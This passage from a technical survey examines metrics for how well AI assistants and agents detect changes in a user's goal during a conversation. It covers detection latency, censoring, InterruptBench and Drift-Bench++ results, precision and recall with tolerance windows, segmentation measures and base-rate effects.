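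With $K=6$, the restricted means are the same as in the column that counts a miss as 6. Their advantage is that $K$ is the same for every conversation and the tester chooses it before seeing the results. The choice of $K$ still affects the ranking. At $K=3$, D scores 1.8 and beats F's 2.5, but at $K=6$ it scores 3.6 and loses. A sensible $K$ is the number of wrong replies users typically tolerate before they give up or start again. Any table of results should also include the share of missed shifts.

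### Conversations that end too soon

If the user in the trip conversation had closed the window after turn 15, assistant B's slow move to the insurance comparison would have counted as a miss, even though a scorer would know only that B's latency was at least 2. Statisticians call such a value *censored*. In medical studies, for example, survival times are censored for patients who are still alive at the end, because researchers know only the minimum time they survived.

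Leaving out censored values makes an assistant look faster than it is, because long latencies are more likely to be cut off than short ones. Counting every censored value as a miss makes the assistant look worse than it is, because it would have detected some of those shifts a reply later. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is calculated reply by reply, using only the conversations still running at each point.

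Suppose an assistant faces ten shifts and registers four of them in its first reply after the shift. Three users leave after one stale reply. Of the remaining three shifts, the assistant registers one at latency 1, one at latency 2 and one not at all. The share still unregistered after the first reply is $6/10 = 0.6$. Only three conversations continue to a second reply, where the assistant registers one of the three shifts, so the share falls to $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$. In the third reply it registers one of the remaining two, so the share falls to $0.4 \times 1/2 = 0.2$.

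| Treatment of the three users who left | Registered by $k=0$ | By $k=1$ | By $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 57% | 71% | 86% |
| Count them as missed | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Treat them as censored | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The last row is right only if the assistant would have done as well with the users who left as with those who stayed. That is doubtful in a chat, because users may leave when they get a reply that still serves their old goal. If they do, the estimate is too favourable. Some endings also make later detection impossible. For example, if an assistant has bought the wrong ticket and closed the task, more turns would not have helped, so the shift is a miss and should stay in the denominator throughout. Testers who write their own conversations can avoid most of these problems by leaving the same number of turns after every shift.

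### InterruptBench and success within k actions

Zou and colleagues published a curve of this type in April 2026, using completed tasks instead of registered shifts. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 human-checked tasks in which an agent clicks and types to use a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop or the shop's management system. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a defective opening request and a later message that restores the original request. In an *addition*, the opening request lacks a detail that the user then supplies. In a *revision*, it contains a wrong detail that the user corrects, and in a *retraction*, it contains an extra requirement that the user removes. Because the opening request is wrong from the start, the later message is more a correction than a change of mind. An addition also keeps all the earlier requirements, so it is closer to a reveal than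 to an intent shift.

The agent first works through the opening request without interruption, which shows how many actions it takes. The researchers then replay that run up to 60% of its length, insert the user's message, and let the agent continue from there. Nothing on the website resets, so a form that the agent has already filled in keeps its old contents. If $a_i$ is the number of actions between the message and success on task $i$, with $a_i = \infty$ for a task the agent never completes, the success rate within $k$ actions is

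$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i \le k].$$

This curve is built like the detection curve but tracks a different event. On additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% by $k=10$ and 55% by $k=30$. Over the same range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from roughly 40% to 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. By $k=30$, DeepSeek-V3.1 was at about 30%, a Qwen3 model at 26% and Mistral Large 3 at 23%.

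Twenty more actions raised Opus's completion rate by only 5 percentage points, so it never completed most of the tasks left unfinished after the tenth action. Mean latency over the successful runs would have made Opus appear to recover in a few actions and hidden the 45% of tasks on which it did not recover.

The curve measures more than detection, because $a_i$ includes the work that remained when the message arrived. An agent can also notice the message and still fail. In one map task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to a university when the user asked it to start from a museum called Randyland instead. In the failed run described by Zou and colleagues, the old starting point stayed in the route form, and the agent reported times for the wrong journey. A lenient rule would have counted an acknowledgement as registration, even though the agent's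 answer was for the old request.

### What an agent achieves without the update

An agent that ignores an update may still succeed, because its answer may happen to satisfy the final request. Zou and colleagues therefore reran each task without the update and judged the result against the same final request. The figures below are calculated from their counts for Opus 4.5, out of 165 tasks of each type.

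| Type of update | Success without the message | Success with it | Success only with it | Success only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22 (13%) | 91 (55%) | 70 | 1 |
| Revision | 4 (2%) | 89 (54%) | 86 | 1 |
| Retraction | 50 (30%) | 85 (52%) | 41 | 6 |

(The appendix captions for revisions and retractions swap two of the labels. The counts here follow the definition in the main text, since the captions would give Opus 4 successes after a revision, while its curve is above 50%.)

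Judged only by its success when given the message, Opus handled all three types about equally well. Compared with the baseline, however, the message made a difference of 85 tasks for revisions, 69 for additions and only 35 for retractions. Removing a requirement often leaves the old answer acceptable. For example, if the user no longer requires free delivery, a product with free delivery may still be the right one. Success is therefore strong evidence that the agent registered a revision but weak evidence that it registered a retraction.

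The 50 successes without a retraction message also raise doubts about the test material. Zou and colleagues required that removing any message would change the correct answer, and they reviewed the messages by hand. Either many retractions did not meet that requirement or the automatic checks accepted answers to the stricter request.

The baseline gives a floor for each curve, but there is no matching ceiling. That would need a run where the agent gets the correct request from the start. Opus failed 73 additions both with and without the message. Some of those may be tasks it can't do under any instructions, and the published results don't distinguish them from tasks where it mishandled the update.

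Another experiment is harder to interpret. The opening request had several defects, and the user sent up to three messages to repair them. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, but each message also supplied missing information, so the rise doesn't show that interruptions are harmless. Zou and colleagues treat DeepSeek's slip from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third message as a sign of poorly integrated updates, but the difference is only one task out of 165.

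The other experiment moved the interruption to different points in the run. Opus did best with late interruptions, while Haiku's score fell from 44% when the interruption came a fifth of the way through to 24% when it came four fifths of the way through. The researchers conclude that smaller models cope worse with late updates. However, Haiku's results at three of the four positions match DeepSeek's to the last digit on every website. Haiku also scores 28% in this experiment when the interruption comes three fifths of the way through, but 37% or 38% for every type of update in the main results for the same position. This looks like a copying error, and the conclusion about smaller models shouldn't be relied on until someone corrects the data.

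### Drift-Bench++: silent shifts and limited patience

Users in InterruptBench state every update, but users in Drift-Bench++, the September 2026 benchmark from *Beyond Oracle Communication*, change their goal silently and lose patience. Researchers at ByteDance and the University of Notre Dame built it from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, a customer-service test. It has 1,780 test cases for WebShop, 555 for retail and 208 for airline.

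In one WebShop case, the user wants wide-leg black jeans with certain features in size 3X-Large, for under 20 dollars, and 14 purchases qualify. The opening request replaces the price limit with a phrase about the user's budget, so 25 purchases fit it. The user may then change the goal by adding a requirement such as faux fur, dropping the size, swapping black for grey, or looking for a different pair of jeans.

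After the change, the user answers questions and judges proposals by the new goal without announcing it. A language model writes the user's messages, while a separate program keeps track of the goal and decides whether a proposal is correct, so the exact scripted turn of each shift is known. Any delay counted from that turn includes the time before the agent had any evidence of the change.

By default the user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question from the agent takes away 2 points and each rejected proposal takes away 4, so two rejected proposals and one question leave none. Browsing takes none. The agent must submit its best answer when too few points remain for another question, or after 40 turns. Both endings are final, so a shift the agent hasn't detected by then is a miss rather than a censored value.

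### Staleness, Reaction and Post-shift Success

All three measures of adaptation in Drift-Bench++ concern *answer-moving* shifts, those that change the set of correct answers. Lowering a price limit from 40 to 30 dollars is not answer-moving if every suitable product costs less than 30. Dropping the size of the jeans is answer-moving because it changes which purchases qualify, even though the number that qualify stays at 14.

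If $S$ is the score for the final submission, the definitions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Staleness} &= P(\text{submission correct for the old goal} \mid \text{failure, answer-moving shift}),\\
\text{Reaction} &= \mathbb{E}[\,t_{\text{acc}} - t_{\text{shift}} \mid S = 1,\ \text{answer-moving shift}\,],\\
\text{Post-shift Success} &= \mathbb{E}[\,S \mid \text{at least one answer-moving shift}\,].
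\end{aligned}$$

The old goal is the one that the last answer-moving shift replaced. To compute Staleness, the program checks failed submissions again, this time against the old goal, and only failures that get this second check count. In Reaction, $t_{\text{shift}}$ is the turn of the last answer-moving shift, and $t_{\text{acc}}$ is the turn of the first proposal that the program accepts at or after $t_{\text{shift}}$. Turns include searches and clicks. Post-shift Success is an average score out of 100 in WebShop, which gives partial credit, and the share of conversations that succeed in the retail and airline tests.

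The main experiment ran every agent on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No Ask can't ask the user questions, while Just Ask can ask freely. Belief Graph maps what it is unsure about and asks about the most important part. The Self-Evolving Playbook tracks and checks the user's requirements, and uses earlier conversations to learn which questions are worth asking. On WebShop they scored as follows.

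| Agent | Staleness | Reaction (turns) | Post-shift Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Ask | 9.7% | 4.23 | 45.9 |
| Belief Graph | 4.4% | 4.75 | 40.8 |
| Just Ask | 8.4% | 8.62 | 48.8 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 8.1% | 10.09 | 53.3 |

No Ask has the fastest Reaction and Self-Evolving has one of the slowest, yet Self-Evolving has the best result after a shift. This is partly because Reaction counts only successes. No Ask succeeds when it can find the right product without help, and those are presumably the easier cases. Its average leaves out its failures after a shift, just as D's mean of 0 left out its six misses.

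Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If Self-Evolving were as fast as No Ask wherever No Ask succeeds, and slower only in its additional successes, those additional successes would have to take about 47 turns each, which is more than the limit of 40. This estimate is rough because it treats the Post-shift scores as success rates, and those scores include partial credit. Still, Self-Evolving is probably slower in many of the conversations that both agents get right.

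*Beyond Oracle Communication* attributes the slower Reaction to the turns that better agents spend on finding out what the user now wants. The timing of the shifts probably contributes as well. Under the benchmark's rules, a scheduled shift takes effect after the user answers a question or just before the program judges a proposal. An agent that asks early therefore starts the clock early, and all its later browsing counts towards Reaction. For No Ask, the clock starts only when it submits a product, after much of the browsing is over. If the product also suits the new goal, its Reaction is 0. (One sample conversation in the paper has the shift occur before anyone speaks, so the program may not always follow these rules.)

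Belief Graph's low Staleness has a different cause. A submission is stale only if it would have been correct for the old goal, so an agent that also fails at the old goal can't produce one. An agent that bought products at random would have a Staleness close to zero. Belief Graph has the lowest overall WebShop score of all the agents, 45.6, so many of its failures probably have nothing to do with an outdated goal.

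The retail results show the same problem more clearly, because each retail conversation either succeeds or fails. Multiplying the failure rate after a shift by Staleness estimates how many of every 100 conversations with an answer-moving shift end on the old goal. This holds only if the program made the second judgement for every failure.

| Agent, retail tasks | Post-shift Success | Staleness | Conversations per 100 that end on the old goal |
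|---|---|---|---|
| No Ask | 33.3% | 65.6% | 44 |
| Just Ask | 56.1% | 72.0% | 32 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 60.5% | 73.9% | 29 |

Self-Evolving has the highest Staleness of the three but the fewest stale outcomes. It cut other failures from about 23 to 10 in every 100, a sharper drop than for stale ones, so stale outcomes became a larger share of the remaining failures. Dividing stale outcomes by all conversations with an answer-moving shift, rather than by failures alone, shows how often users end up with the old goal.

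Post-shift Success includes the failures and is the safest of the three measures for comparing agents, but the agent's behaviour can still affect which conversations contain a shift. The default simulated user can change goal from the start. The Dependent user does so only after the agent has used up about a third of the available patience or asked a question that prompts a rethink. If the agent gets the task right before then, no shift occurs and the conversation is left out of the measure. On the retail tasks with Dependent users, Self-Evolving succeeded in 78.3% of all conversations but in 33.6% of those with an answer-moving shift, compared with 71.4% and 60.5% with the default user. The large gap for Dependent users may partly reflect which conversations remained, as well as how the agent handled the change.

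Turning shifts off gives a cleaner comparison, because every conversation stays in the calculation. Without shifts, Just Ask and Self-Evolving did about equally well on the retail tasks, at 86.9% and 86.4%. With shifts, they fell to 67.6% and 71.4%, so Self-Evolving's advantage on these tasks appears only when the goal can change. No Ask lost the most, falling from 73.4% to 49.9%. This comparison measures the total damage from shifts, including delays and misses, but it can't show how an agent would behave when something only sounds like a change of goal.

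### The evidence from production sessions

*Beyond Oracle Communication* also examines 16,596 sessions between real users and a deployed agent over ten weeks. Two language models from different families judged whether the user's later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which the judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user first wrote and what they wanted. All four of the benchmark's types of goal change occurred. Sessions with a mismatch needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than comparable sessions without one.

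The 23.7% figure counts any mismatch, including a vague or mistaken opening request from a user whose goal never changed, so it doesn't measure how often intent shifts. It also covers only sessions with at least two user messages, which excludes users who gave up after one bad reply. Other researchers can't check the labels because the platform is anonymous, its owner does not disclose how it assigned intents and quality scores, and the sessions are not public.

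The judges could recognise a change of goal only from what the user later wrote. If a user silently changed their mind, received an answer to the old request and left, the session would look like one with no change. The analysis therefore could not have counted this type of missed shift, and it reports no detection latencies.

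## Turn-level precision and recall

Latency and the share of missed shifts measure only what an assistant does after the user's goal changes. Precision and recall compare the turns where the assistant changed course with the turns where the user did, so they also cover turns without a shift.

### Matching detections to shifts

Let $S$ be the set of shift turns and $D$ the set of turns where the assistant reports a shift, either with an explicit label or by replying as if the goal had changed. A detection at turn $d$ can match a shift at turn $s$ if it takes up the right new goal and

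$$0 \le d - s \le w.$$

The number $w$ is the tolerance window. Each detection can match at most one shift, and each shift at most one detection. If $m$ is the largest possible number of such pairs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{|S|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{|D| + |S|}.$$

Precision is the share of the assistant's detections that were real shifts, and recall is the share of real shifts that it detected. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high.

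In the trip conversation, the user's goal shifts at turns 6 and 14. Leaving aside its return to May for now, assistant A changes course at turns 6, 10 and 14, while assistant B does so at turns 8 and 16.

| Window $w$ | A: precision, recall, F1 | B: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 1, 0.80 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.67, 1, 0.80 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.67, 1, 0.80 | 1, 1, 1 |

Allowing a tolerance of two turns reverses the ranking, because a narrower window counts each of B's late switches as both a miss and a false alarm. Testers should therefore report results for several windows. Recall at window $w$ equals the height of the cumulative detection curve at $k = w$, so precision is the only new information for a tester who has already plotted that curve.

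A correct detection must also take up the right goal, which is easy to overlook because many benchmarks compare only positions. If A had answered the request for an insurance comparison at turn 14 by comparing rental cars, the scorer should record a missed shift and a false alarm, even though A would have switched at the right turn.

One-to-one matching matters for assistants that switch often. *When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025), a preprint on scoring programs that divide conversations by topic, mainly uses a more lenient rule that counts any number of detections near the same boundary as correct. This is meant to measure where a program places its boundaries separately from how many it places. Suppose a conversation had two real shifts, an assistant reported a shift at every turn from 2 to 20, and the scorer checked only positions, with a window of two later turns. One-to-one matching would give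 the assistant a precision of 2/19 and an F1 of 0.19. Under the lenient rule, 6 of its 19 detections would count as correct and its F1 would be 0.48, which is far too high for an assistant that changes course after every message.

### Whether returning to the right goal is another false alarm

Counting A's return to May at turn 12 as a second false alarm would lower its precision to 1/2 and its F1 to 0.67. But an assistant that kept planning for June until turn 14 would then have an F1 of 0.80, despite giving two more wrong replies than A.

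A return that only undoes a false alarm should therefore be excluded from $D$. The scorer can separately record how long the detour lasted, which is two replies for A. If A went back to May and then moved to June again without a new prompt, the second move would be a new false alarm.

Some scoring rules accept detections on either side of a shift, which can lead to the opposite mistake. A's return at turn 12 falls two turns before the real shift at turn 14. A rule that accepted detections within two turns either way, checked only their positions and allowed duplicates would count this return as correct. A's F1 would then rise to 0.86 because A had made a mistake and corrected it.

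### What a tolerance window is for

A window can allow the assistant some delay, or it can allow for doubt about when the shift happened. That doubt is a strong reason to use a window in ordinary conversation. For *TIAGE*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2021) had 25 annotators mark topic shifts in 500 written small-talk conversations between people, with two annotators for each of the 7,861 turns. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.479, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The conversations averaged 3.5 shifts in about 15.6 turns. If both annotators marked shifts at that rate, they agreed on about 82% of turns, compared with 65% expected by chance.

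Xie and colleagues treated one annotator's marks as correct and scored the other's against them, which gave a precision of 0.687, a recall of 0.607 and an F1 of 0.644. A language model trained on the annotations reached an F1 of 0.682. It had probably learned the annotators' habits, since a program can't be much better than people when people set the standard. An F1 of 0.65 on such data may be close to the best that exact matching allows, but it would be poor on conversations with announced shifts.

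Xie and colleagues also encouraged annotators to consider the two turns after the one they were marking. That helps with topics that change slowly, but a live assistant has to reply before those turns exist, so some of the marked shifts may have been impossible to recognise at the time.

Topic shifts also differ from intent shifts. An annotator labeling topic shifts in the trip conversation might mark turn 8, where the user moves from hotels to restaurants without changing the goal, and leave turn 6 unmarked because Porto and Lisbon are both destinations for the same holiday. Scores on topic-shift datasets are useful for studying the measures, but they are weak evidence of whether an assistant notices a revised requirement.

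The shift may have come earlier or later than the labelled turn, so the window should cover the range over which annotators disagree. An allowance for delay should extend the window only forwards. If annotators place the end of a price limit anywhere from turn 8 to turn 11, and the tester allows two turns of delay, detections from turn 8 to turn 13 should count.

Wider windows also make it easier to score by luck. In the trip conversation, a detection placed at random between turns 2 and 20 has a 2 in 19 chance of matching a shift exactly, but a 6 in 19 chance if the window includes the two turns after each shift. Coen measured how much luck can contribute on three datasets, allowing one message either way. The datasets were TIAGE, from Xie and colleagues; SuperSeg, which contains conversations based on documents; and DialSeg711, which joins unrelated conversations together. One baseline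 placed boundaries at random but used the correct number for each conversation.

| Dataset | F1 of random boundaries | F1 of Coen's trained model | Boundaries the model placed per true boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIAGE | 0.664 | 0.512 | 0.76 |
| SuperSeg | 0.678 | 0.584 | 0.81 |
| DialSeg711 | 0.528 | 0.767 | 2.53 |

On two of the three datasets, random boundaries beat a trained model. The random baseline has an advantage because it uses the number of shifts in each conversation, which no real detector knows in advance. The averaging method also helps it. Coen calculates F1 for each conversation before averaging, and a program that reports nothing gets a perfect 1 in a conversation without boundaries. A program that never reports a boundary therefore scores 0.14 on TIAGE. Pooling all detections and shifts before calculating F1 would give that program 0, which is more accurate because it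 detects nothing.

Coen concludes that F1 often reflects how closely the number of detections matches the number of annotated boundaries, and recommends publishing the ratio between them. The ratio is 1.5 for A and 1 for B. It is worth including but can't replace precision, because an assistant that misses one shift and reports one that didn't happen also gets a ratio of 1.

### Measures that treat early and late detections alike

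Researchers who divide finished texts into topics have long used two other measures, $P_k$ and WindowDiff. Both slide a fixed-length window along the text and compare the true segments with the predicted ones. Coen traces $P_k$ to a 1999 paper by Beeferman and colleagues, and WindowDiff to a 2002 paper by Pevzner and Hearst that tried to correct the biases of $P_k$.

For a conversation of $T$ turns, $P_k$ asks of each pair of turns $i$ and $i+k$ whether they belong to the same segment. Let $\delta(i, i+k)$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Then

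$$P_k = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=1}^{T-k} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\delta_{\text{true}}(i,i+k) \ne \delta_{\text{pred}}(i,i+k)\bigr].$$

WindowDiff compares the number of boundaries $b$ between the two turns instead:

$$\text{WD} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=1}^{T-k} \mathbb{1}\bigl[b_{\text{true}}(i,i+k) \ne b_{\text{pred}}(i,i+k)\bigr].$$

Both are error rates, so 0 is perfect. People usually set $k$ to half the average length of a true segment, which is about 3 in the trip conversation.

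Change-point detection, the statistical task of finding where a series of measurements starts to behave differently, has a similar metric called F1 with a margin. A detection counts if $|d - s| \le M$, and each true change can be credited only once. This is the F1 defined above, except that the window extends in both directions.

Another assistant, G, shows what these measures have in common. It switches to Porto at turn 4 and to the insurance comparison at turn 12, each time two turns before the user asks.

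| Assistant | Changes course at | $P_k$ | WindowDiff | F1, margin of 2 either way | F1, window of 2 later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 10, 14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 8, 16 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 4, 12 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last column separates B from G. The other three score a switch two turns early the same as one two turns late. $P_k$ and WindowDiff give the same values here but differ when several boundaries fall close together. If the scorer includes A's return to May, $P_k$ rises to 0.24 and WindowDiff to 0.29. Between turns 11 and 14, for instance, the true segments have one boundary and A's have two. $P_k$ records no error because both have at least one boundary, while WindowDiff records an error because the numbers of boundaries differ.

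Treating early and late switches alike makes sense for a finished transcript. Someone filing the Porto and insurance discussions separately loses about as much if the cut comes two turns early as if it comes two turns late. The errors differ in a live conversation, where B gives replies that were right until the user changed the goal, while G acts on a goal the user has never mentioned. G had no evidence for either switch, and would have been wrong indefinitely if the user had stayed with Lisbon.

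If a user's goal changes before they announce it, a scorer that counts from the announcement can mark a legitimate detection as early. The solution is to count from the turn where the change can first be inferred, as with latency, rather than to widen the window backwards.

Other segmentation measures miss a different kind of error. Coen recommends purity, which takes each predicted segment, finds the true segment that contributes most of its turns, and gives the share of all turns that belong to these main segments. A's move to June starts and ends within the Porto discussion, so A still has a purity of 1. This suits Coen's purpose, because an extra boundary within a topic often just divides the topic more finely, but here the extra switch makes the assistant plan for the wrong month.

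### Marking the change and serving the right goal

All of these scores depend on where the assistant changes course. A scorer can instead ask at every turn whether the reply serves the active intent. If $g_t$ is the active intent at turn $t$ and $\hat g_t$ is the one the reply serves, then

$$\text{goal accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[\hat g_t = g_t].$$

A is right on 18 of 20 turns and B on 16. An assistant that never left the Lisbon itinerary would be right on only 5, because its error would last from turn 6 to the end. Goal accuracy therefore reflects how long an error lasts, which a count of boundaries leaves out. It doesn't distinguish early switches from late ones, since G is also right on 16 turns, but a scorer can label each wrong reply as stale, like B's, or premature, like G's.

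Models can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Continuity* by joining the opening of one conversation to the opening of another. The first message after the join is a pivot, and every later message on the same subject is a refinement. For each message, the model had to write an answer, label the message as a pivot or a refinement, and list the earlier messages that were relevant to it. The list should be empty at a pivot, and the over-carry rate is the share of pivots where it isn't.

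They used factual questions from the TopiOCQA dataset and personal chats from the MSC dataset. These are five of the ten models they tested, all from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Pivot F1, factual questions | Over-carry | Pivot F1, personal chats | Over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 45% | 0.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0% | 0.62 | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 1% | 0.70 | 11% |
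| o3 | 0.97 | 0% | 0.76 | 31% |

On the personal chats, GPT-4o-mini had the best F1 of all ten models for detecting pivots, but it listed old messages as relevant at every pivot. On the factual questions, Phi-4 almost never kept old messages at a pivot, but it often put the pivots in the wrong place. Judging either model by only one of these scores would have been misleading.

The over-carry rate works here because the two halves of each conversation are unrelated. In the trip conversation, by contrast, the city, the month and the two travellers carry over from the itinerary to the insurance comparison, so an empty list would be an error. The rate also measures only what a model lists as relevant, and Sinha and colleagues did not check whether the answers got worse. Their labels also leave out many kinds of goal change. For example, a user who replaces Lisbon with Porto is still discussing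 the same holiday, so the scheme would presumably label that message a refinement.

Adding a short phrase such as "switching gears" at the join raised every model's pivot F1 on both datasets. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B on the personal chats, from 0.55 to 0.77. A test in which users announce their shifts will therefore produce higher scores than an otherwise identical test in which they don't.

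### Scoring turns or whole conversations

Per-turn goal accuracy can be high even when most conversations contain an error. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (Yoon, Son and colleagues, 2025) introduces TACT, a dataset in which users alternate between ordinary chat and tasks such as booking a hotel. At each turn, a model has to recognise whether the user is chatting or wants something done and, if they want something done, what it is. A conversation counts as correct only if the model gets every turn right.

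| Model | Turns correct | Conversations entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on TACT | 96.4% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on FusedChat | 88.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on InterfereChat | 84.3% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o, given four examples | 86.9% | 36.8% |

FusedChat and InterfereChat are older datasets that also mix tasks with chat. The model trained on FusedChat did better per turn than the one trained on InterfereChat but slightly worse per conversation, which is possible because its errors affected more conversations.

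The comparison can show whether errors come in runs. The conversations average about 15 turns, so the user probably has 7 or 8. If GPT-4o's errors fell independently on 13.1% of those turns, about 35% of conversations would be free of errors. The same calculation gives 76% for the model trained on TACT. Both figures are close to the measured values, so these errors seem scattered. Stale-goal persistence would produce runs of errors, like B's at turns 6 and 7. For the same number of wrong turns, runs leave more conversations free of errors.

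The conversation score is too strict to use alone. A and B both fail it, as would almost any assistant in a 100-turn conversation.

Yoon and colleagues also count how often an agent itself tries to switch between chat and task, and how often the user goes along. GPT-4o with four examples made 1.58 attempts per conversation, of which 0.87 (55%) succeeded. The model trained on TACT made 1.32 attempts, of which 98% succeeded. This success rate resembles precision, with the user's response deciding whether each switch was right. There is no matching measure of recall, because nobody counted the switches users would have welcomed but the agent never attempted.

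### Why rare shifts distort the scores

Plain accuracy over shift labels is misleading because most turns contain no shift. In the trip conversation, a detector that never reports a shift labels 18 of 20 turns correctly, while B labels only 16 correctly under exact matching.

Precision has its own problem. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, or the share of turns that contain a shift, let $r$ be recall, and let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of turns without a shift where the detector reports one. Then

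$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If a detector catches 90% of shifts and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other turns, its precision depends heavily on $\pi$, the share of turns that contain a shift.

| Turns with a shift | Accuracy if it never reports one | Accuracy of the detector | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22%, as in TIAGE | 78% | 94% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 94% | 67% |
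| 2% | 98% | 95% | 27% |

The detector behaves the same way in each row. When shifts are rare, however, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits, because there are so many turns without a shift. In the 2% row, the detector is less accurate than one that never flags a shift.

This effect changes how the results from Sinha and colleagues should be read. They give one F1 for pivots and another for refinements, and together with the base rate these determine how many pivots each model missed and how many it invented. The factual set has 625 conversations, each apparently with a single pivot, and 5,700 scored turns, so the base rate is 11%. On that basis, eight of the ten models caught practically every pivot, and nearly all of their errors were false alarms. GPT-4o raised a false alarm on about 11% of refinements, which was enough to make almost half of its reported pivots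 wrong. Phi-4 did so on about 42%, and more than three quarters of its reported pivots were wrong. (Llama 3.1 8B missed roughly 18% of pivots, and o3 made too few errors for the rounded scores to show which kind they were.)

On the factual questions, most of the language models tended to flag topic shifts that had not happened, although the abstract of *Beyond Continuity* says that models often miss shifts. Misses were more common in the personal chats, where the same calculation suggests that o3 caught about 70% of pivots and Llama about half.

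The base rate may also explain the results of a separate test by Sinha and colleagues, in which each conversation had one pivot between turns 2 and 20. For most models, the pivot F1 fell as the pivot came later. They conclude that later pivots are much harder to detect, but a later pivot also comes after more refinements, each of which is a chance for a false alarm. A model that caught every pivot and raised a false alarm on 11% of refinements would have an F1 of about 0.86 with the pivot at turn 5 and 0.50 with the pivot at turn 20, even without counting false alarms after the pivot. Recall at each position would show whether the models got worse at detecting later pivots. The over-carry rate, which they calculate only at pivots, fluctuated without a clear trend.

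Natural topic shifts seem to be harder to catch than those created by joining separate conversations. *Def-DTS* (2025) introduces a method that finds topic shifts by sorting utterances by intent, and compares it with other methods. Among the utterances this method labelled correctly, the others were right on about 80–85% of those without a shift but only 20–50% of those with one. These figures are not recall rates, because they cover only utterances that the new method got right. Among the utterances it got wrong, though, the other methods also got 80% of the shifts wrong, compared with half of the utterances without one. A benchmark made of joined conversations will therefore tend to show too many false alarms and too few misses for an assistant whose users change direction gradually.

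Nobody has published a good base rate for intent shifts in real use. The closest figures from 2026 are in *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected conversations with AI assistants to predict each user's next query. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify how that query related to the conversation before it. In over half of cases, the user went deeper into the same topic. In about 40%, the user either asked for something to be made from the previous answer or moved to a connected topic. (This share is nearly 40% in the text and over 40% in a caption, and neither gives separate figures for the two types.) The remaining queries challenged the assistant's answer.

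The 40% can't serve as a base rate for intent shifts, because the true share of turns with one could be well above or below it. Asking the assistant to turn a summary into an email is a new task, but the user has usually finished with the old one. The classification has no category for revised or withdrawn requirements, which may occur in any of the existing ones. The researchers also removed queries they considered unpredictable, including random changes of topic, and this step rejected about 80% of the conversations that had passed the first filters.

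Until someone measures it, testers should publish recall and the false-alarm rate alongside precision, so that others can calculate precision for their own users. If GPT-4o kept the rates it had on the factual questions, about 70% of the shifts it reported would be real in a service where 20% of turns contained a shift, but only 16% would be real if 2% of turns did.

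## Testing both errors on matched conversations

A false-alarm rate is not very informative unless some of the turns without a shift give the assistant a reason to switch. The clearest reason is a rejected proposal, such as the trip in June. Without rejected proposals, an assistant can get full marks on the test while ignoring what the user decides.

### Two policies that ignore the user's decision

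Suppose an assistant can solve every task, but its policy is either to adopt the latest change mentioned or never to change anything. A tester runs each task in three versions: one with no proposed change, one where the user accepts a proposed change, and one where the user rejects the same proposal.

| Policy | No proposal | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted and rejected versions both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
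| Adopt the latest change mentioned | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Never change | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follow the user's decision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With accepted changes alone, the first policy looks perfect. With rejected changes alone, the second one does. Even an average over all three versions gives each of them 67%. The last column is stricter. If $a_i$ is 1 when the assistant gets task $i$ right after an acceptance, and $r_i$ is 1 when it gets the same task right after a rejection, the score over $N$ tasks is

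$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i r_i.$$

Working out what the two policies would score on a benchmark takes a few minutes and doesn't require running a model.

### A test in which every change takes effect

The first policy gets full marks in the July 2026 experiments by Tack and colleagues. The researchers take a problem with a known answer, make it the user's final request, and write the earlier turns backwards from there. To create a revision, a language model replaces one detail with a wrong value, which the user states first and later corrects. To create a switch, the model invents an earlier task that shares some details with the final one. Every scripted revision takes effect, and no user proposes a change and then drops it. The researchers also check that details belonging only to the earlier tasks don't alter the final answer. An assistant that always uses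 the latest task and the latest value of each detail will therefore be right every time, provided it can solve the problem.

The tested models still did worse than on single messages. The test used 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and each listed type of transition occurred twice.

| Transitions in the conversation | GPT 5.1 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one complete message) | 98.0% | 99.0% |
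| Reveals | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Revisions | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Switches | 87.0% | 87.5% |
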